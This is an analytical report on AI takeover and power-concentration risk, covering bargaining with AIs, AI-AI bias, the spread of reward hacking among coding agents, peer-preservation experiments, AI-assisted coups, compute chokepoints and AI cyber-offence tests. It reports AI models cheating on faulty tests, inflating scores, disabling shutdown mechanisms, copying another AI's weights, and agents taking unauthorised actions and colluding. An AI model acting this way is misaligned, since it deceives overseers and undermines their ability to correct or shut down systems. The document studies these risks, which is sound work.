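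### Bargaining with one AI against the others

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggests that one AI might do better by siding with people. In the commenter's example, three AIs that overthrew humanity would each get a third of everything. People could instead offer one of them 80 percent of all future resources if it used humanity's existing resources to defeat the other two. Finnveden accepts that this isn't impossible but doubts that people would credibly offer so much. He thinks the chance that they would is below 50 percent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover.

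A smaller offer might work if the AIs distrust each other. Suppose a plot by three AIs succeeds 90 percent of the time if nobody reveals it, so each expects 30 percent of all resources. If someone reveals it, the others get nothing. People offer 20 percent to the first AI that reports the plot. If an AI thinks another will report first with probability *r*, staying in the plot is worth 30 × (1 − *r*) percent, which is less than 20 when *r* is above one-third. If the AI only half believes that people will pay, the reward is worth 10 percent to it, and *r* has to be above two-thirds for reporting to be the better choice.

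Davidson thinks people have an advantage in making believable promises because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. An AI that plans to break the law and lie to people gives other AIs a reason to doubt its word. Similarly, revolutionaries often turn on each other once they have destroyed the old legal order. Davidson adds that an AI with limited wants might accept a small share, which a few people could give it without the agreement of all humanity.

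Finnveden expects the AIs to arrange a takeover that leaves each of them with power over the others, which would be firmer than relying on promises. He also points out that a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that later governments wouldn't reverse, though an AI with limited wants might be satisfied with a large holding of bitcoin. If two AIs accuse each other of plotting, people may be unable to tell which is honest. Davidson concedes that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not.

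Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thinks any such bargain with a superintelligence would be fake. People couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it, and the AI would betray them when they were no longer useful. Asking the AI for tools to verify the deal wouldn't help, because it would design tools that failed in ways people couldn't detect. Ruthenis thinks that even if the AI offered a mathematical guarantee, it could exploit errors in the program that checks the proof or in people's understanding of what it proves.

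This argument is strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for a modestly superhuman AI. People can check some evidence without trusting whoever supplied it. If an AI reports that another has hidden a copy of itself on a certain server, an engineer can look there. People can also reward an AI in stages, for example with computing time each month in return for useful information. The AI then has a reason to keep cooperating until it can get computing time without them.

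### Whether models favour one another

Several experiments have tested how current AI models treat each other, though none has tested an alliance of superhuman AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models describe 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that people had also described. The same models then chose between the human and AI descriptions. For products, every model chose the AI description more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 had written it, the models chose it 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time.

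This preference doesn't seem to be loyalty. Nobody told the models who had written each description, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such, as Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. The extra preference was only 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6), which could easily be due to chance. The order of the two descriptions decided about 40 percent of the choices in a typical run.

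Other experiments have found that models do prefer their own writing. In one, models screening job applications favoured CVs they had written over those written by people or other models. A strong preference of this kind would divide AI systems, because each would favour itself over the rest.

Even a shared taste in prose among AI systems could hurt people who don't use AI. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and only one uses a description written by GPT-4. If 36 percent of human buyers and 80 percent of AI shopping assistants choose that shop, it gets 58 percent of sales when assistants make half the purchases. The shop's owner may be a person, so the advantage goes to people with AI tools as well as to AI sellers. In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) warn that the price of a good model could become a tax on taking part in the market.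 They also consider a worse case, in which companies reserve the best models for their own AI agents.

### How cheating spreads

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

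Rejecting cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating spread to 30 percent of agents within a few rounds.

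Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and shows them a method. Agents could copy it for either reason without being loyal to the cheater. When the cheater recommended the trick in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 2 cheated after two warnings.

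The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. These differences support Drexler's advice to mix models, since a mixed team is more likely to include an agent that objects.

### Protecting another AI

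*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behaviour that looks more like solidarity. In one test, an agent graded another AI's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other's shutdown. In another, an agent had to move recent files off a server before the server closed, and the other AI's weights were too old to qualify. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying weights to another server. The highest rate was 99 percent, and models did this more for an AI that had cooperated with them.

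The researchers don't know why, but according to Fortune (2026), they suggest that models may have learned the pattern from human writing, may avoid harming other agents in general, or may have something like "AI solidarity". Later tests make solidarity a less likely explanation. When other researchers replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models they compared protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI.

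A general reluctance to harm colleagues would still be a problem for Drexler's scheme, which depends on AI critics to report bad work. A critic that inflates a failing system's score, for whatever reason, is not a useful check on that system.

AI agents have also helped one another outside experiments. OpenAI's internal agents, which broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, had set up a message board without permission and taken unauthorised actions to help each other. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that such incidents don't show AI rebelling. They say a language model continues a story that its instructions and data have begun and can't step back to judge whether the story makes sense, so the plan it follows is never really its own.

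That view is hard to test, and an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the plan belongs to the agents. But similar behaviour or help with a task isn't enough to form a lasting bloc. Its members have to pursue an outcome that outlasts their separate jobs, expect others to pursue it too, and make sacrifices for it. Drivers in a traffic jam all brake when the car in front does, without a common plan, and Vaid's agents behaved in much the same way. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. The Hugging Face agents came closer to a common purpose because they organised themselves, though it isn't evident that they did so for anything beyond their current task.

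### AI on the side of a human faction

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still help that owner take power from everyone else. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) sees people using AI against other people as a greater danger than an AI turning on humanity. The gap in power could open between groups of people, with AI systems working for one side or both.

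People who want to seize a state have always needed help from others. The coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Any officer who hears of a plot may also report it, so a large human conspiracy is as hard to keep secret as a large one among varied AIs. AI systems that obeyed their commander without question would remove the risks of refusal and exposure.

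In a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways people could use AI to stage a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later tests, approves and deploys. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill in hacking, strategy and weapons design to gain power. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

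AI could replace soldiers and clerks once it is obedient, plentiful and good enough at their jobs, even if it is no smarter than the best person. A coup of this kind could therefore come before AI is even modestly superhuman. The people who lost power would understand their new rulers, who would be human. But they would be less able to resist or bargain, because the rulers would no longer depend on their labour or military service. An AI with goals of its own might also back one faction to gain power for itself, much as Cortés used the Aztecs' enemies.

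Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It also calls for many parties to have access to frontier AI and for the people who control its development to be accountable. Finnveden thinks a government may want several companies to supply AI for its armed forces, so that different units could run different systems. That would make it harder for the head of one company to stage a coup, though Finnveden warns that the systems might still collude if they all had goals of their own. Kokotajlo doubts that the United States would accept the cost and delay of such precautions if it were racing China and already trusted the leading company's AI.

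Kokotajlo and Finnveden also disagree about how much outside pressure could achieve. Kokotajlo points out that many people don't want a few executives and a president to hold unaccountable power by making AI loyal to themselves, yet OpenAI hasn't adopted the reforms that outside experts would put first. Finnveden replies that a few charities would have little influence, but an overwhelming majority of civil society together with the US government would have a lot.

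### Whether people can trust their tools

Franzen expects that people could defend themselves with other AI systems of comparable power that share human goals. Buterin similarly wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo answers that in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

A disloyal AI tool can be worse than none, because it weakens its users and strengthens their opponents. Suppose people have 100 AI agents defending a network against 50 equally good attackers. If 40 of the defenders secretly work for the attackers, people have 60 agents against 90. This can happen even if the tool has no goals of its own. For example, a country that buys its security software from a foreign AI company may get a system that obeys the company rather than the country.

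Knowing which AI systems to trust may matter as much as knowing how to build trustworthy ones. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, notes that an AI with hidden goals would have to stop people from discovering methods that could reveal those goals. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat smarter than people. Monitoring can catch misbehaviour, but AI systems can learn to hide it.

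People could use one company's AI to check another's, provided that the checker is nearly as capable and doesn't share the other's faults or loyalties. Kokotajlo doubts that such a checker would exist in the *AI 2027* scenario. The only system close to the leading American company's belongs to a Chinese company that has raced just as recklessly, so it might have hidden goals too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it. In a less concentrated industry, a government could compare advice from several independent systems. But a hospital or small country with access to only one strong model would have no comparable system to check it against.

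## Infrastructure, access to strong models and cyber defence in 2026

A government that can't tell whether an AI is loyal could still cut off the AI's electricity if the computers running it are within the country's borders. How useful this control is depends on what a leading AI system needs, who supplies those things, and how long the system could keep running without new supplies.

### What a leading model runs on

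Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that run AI, and Google and Amazon design some of their own. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Three other companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Data centres house the finished servers, and the largest centres draw about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces.

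The times in the last column are rough guesses.

| What AI needs | Who controls it | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | a few large technology companies | the computers stop at once |
| Electricity | power companies, or data centres with their own turbines | the computers stop when backup power runs out, in hours or days |
| New chips | Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers | capacity stops growing within months |
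| Repairs | technicians and parts suppliers | capacity shrinks over months and years |
| Chip-making machines | ASML and its suppliers | chip factories can't expand, and wear out over years |

AI hardware breaks often. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, on a system of 16,384 chips. Most were hardware faults. Software restarted the run nearly every time with little human help, but people still had to replace broken parts. Even so, a data centre without technicians might decline slowly. If 9 percent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 62 percent would still work after five years. Pumps and cooling equipment would probably fail sooner.

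Refusing to sell chips is a slow way to stop an AI, but it needs few people to agree. If TSMC alone stopped production, the world would lose most of its supply of advanced chips. The owners of many computers in many countries would have to act to stop every copy of a model that had spread.

People also have to know that an AI is disloyal before they can stop it. Its developer buys its chips and electricity, so the AI doesn't have to bargain for either while the company trusts it. TSMC's engineers can't tell which of their chips will run a disloyal AI.

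This control weakens as people rely more on AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A country that shut down its AI could face similar disruption for as long as the shutdown lasted. If AI did 5 percent of a country's work and nobody could fill in, a month without it would cost about 0.4 percent of a year's output. If AI did half the work, the month would cost more than 4 percent, and far more if the other half couldn't continue without it. Hospitals and power companies would ask for exemptions, which would leave some AI running.

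Robots could further reduce AI's dependence on people by doing the repairs. The world has roughly 5 million industrial robots, but most are arms fixed to a factory floor. Swapping a failed server in a standard rack is fairly easy to automate. Repairing an old substation after a storm or making the parts of an ASML machine is much harder. Robots will therefore probably maintain data centres long before they can run the whole supply chain. During that period, an AI might be able to keep its existing computers running without people but not add many more.

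### How far behind everyone else is

Control over supplies is more useful to people whose own AI is nearly as good as the strongest, because they are more likely to notice a threat in time. Companies use their best models privately before selling them, which makes it hard to measure how far behind everyone else's models are. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, 2026, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw infers from the labels on a chart OpenAI published that the proof came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model built on the same initial training. If so, OpenAI had that capability at least ten weeks before its customers did.

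Models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity tasks in 2025, and by less in a later comparison. But that comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the jumps that leading models have made since February 2026.

Better software around a weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), a cheap program that guides a model through the task then closed the gap. This helps defenders who use older models, but it helps attackers who use them just as much.

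By the lag formula, a lag of a fixed number of months matters more when AI improves faster. The best outside evidence on the pace inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

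Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

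When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Taken literally, these figures mean that Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress at the old pace in one year while the field made 1.4, so it gained half a year on the field. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may instead have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

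Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. If that is right, Anthropic's lead rests partly on discoveries its rivals don't have, and Kokotajlo's analysis implies that this kind of lead lasts longest. The secrecy also means the public learns about the strongest models late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published only in November, found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

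OpenAI's figures suggest an even sharper change. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on unseen code from its own software. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, measured before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

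This may be a one-time recovery. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures do not show the same break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. The twofold estimate is therefore a safer guide to the balance between people and AI than the sevenfold one.

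### Proposals to hold back the strongest models

The lag could soon become much longer if companies decide not to release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some of those models have been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, reports that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models.

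If a company kept its models to itself, the lag for everyone else would grow by a month every month until another developer caught up. If it released only narrower products, the lag would be short in some fields and long in others. For example, a hospital might get an excellent diagnostic system while nobody outside the company had a comparable system for planning or research. If one company stopped training, its rivals could catch up and then overtake it.

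Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An uncontrolled model inside a company can still reach that company's computers, and outsiders would have no similar model to investigate it with.

Amodei proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. Under the law he outlined, a leading company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another and both must wait three months when they reach the same level. The follower gains three months during the leader's wait and loses them during its own, so the lag returns to four months. But the lead matters less if everyone moves more slowly. If a new generation takes six months and the wait adds three, a four-month lead shrinks from two-thirds of a generation to less than half. The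 true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the new model. A company the law didn't cover, such as one in another country, could gain up to three months on the leader during each wait.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed later that month that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This could shrink the lag between companies much more than a fixed wait would. If a leader six months ahead spends five months developing safeguards at a limit, and a follower can adopt them on reaching it, the lead falls to one month. If the follower has to develop its own safeguards, much of the old lag could return. People outside the companies benefit only if the companies release their models at the limit.

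The limits also need a measure of ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommends perplexity as a common measure and publishes OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures but objects that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

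Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company that had reached an agreed limit on loss could keep pulling ahead through reinforcement learning while the official figures showed it level with its rivals. It could also use the time to find better training methods and advance quickly as soon as the limit rose. Loss also depends on the text being predicted, so companies would have to test their models on the same text to make the results comparable.

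### The Zero Energy test

A lag of a few months could matter soonest in cybersecurity, since an attack needs little equipment. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weak route for models to find. The models' only goal was to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

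AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

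OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, about four months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November. On this task, GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An index of average ability would not show such a difference. However, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

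Progress since the spring has been very fast. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

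The test is much weaker evidence about defended networks, because no security team, human or AI, was watching. Defenders would have had a median of more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and disconnect it, and over five hours even in its fastest run. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder had already got a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network than of how easily it can get in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users.

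Some of these limits could mean that the results understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results a floor, because better supporting software, larger budgets or a skilled person directing the model might all improve them. An attacker could also afford to fail against almost every target, since a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at $168 a run.

In effect, AISI compared an AI with the work people had done beforehand. This fairly represents the many organisations where nobody watches the network at night, but it leaves out what people with AI tools could do during an attack.

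### Whether defenders keep pace

Defenders have AI too. The public release of OpenAI's model refuses many security requests, but approved security users can apply for a more permissive version through a programme called Daybreak, as Thesis9 explains. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is also testing leading models for its own defence.

AI is already helping people repair software at an unusual rate. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports these figures from a speech by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers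 exploiting flaws.

By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and many attackers relied on cheap open-weight models or resold access. The attacks therefore didn't depend on having the strongest AI. They succeeded against organisations that hadn't fixed known problems, and a better model wouldn't help those organisations unless someone acted on its advice.

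An NCSC official, David Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an attacker loses little if its agent crashes a hospital computer, but if the hospital's own agent crashes one while installing a fix, it could endanger a patient in the middle of an operation. So the hospital has to test changes, choose a quiet hour and get permission from whoever depends on the machine.

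This waiting can cancel much of the benefit of AI. Suppose defenders take 20 days to find and fix a flaw, users take another 30 to install the fix, and attackers working separately also need 20 days to find the flaw. The table shows what happens when AI makes the technical work on both sides ten times faster, with days counted from when the attackers start looking.

| Case | Attackers find the flaw | Users have the fix | Days exposed |
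|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 20 | day 50 | 30 |
| Both sides ten times faster | day 2 | day 32 | 30 |
| The same, with installation in one day | day 2 | day 3 | 1 |
| The same, with installation in 30 days but a 30-day head start for defenders | day 2 | day 2 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders have equally strong AI, each flaw stays open for as long as before, and attackers can search for many more flaws in that time. Early access for defenders can close the gap only if it lasts about as long as it takes to install fixes. A head start of 10 days would still leave users exposed for 20. Even the last row is optimistic, since attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw before everyone has installed it.

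On present evidence, defenders are keeping up with finding and fixing flaws but are probably falling behind on installing the fixes. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy test by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing updates quickly has its own risks. The CrowdStrike update did its damage by reaching millions of computers before anyone caught the mistake. Companies can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and waiting an hour or two to see whether they fail.

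Some equipment will never get a security fix because its maker has gone out of business or because installing one would mean halting a factory. Its owners can disconnect it or replace it. Disconnecting a machine also protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet, so doing this may help these owners more than access to a stronger model would.
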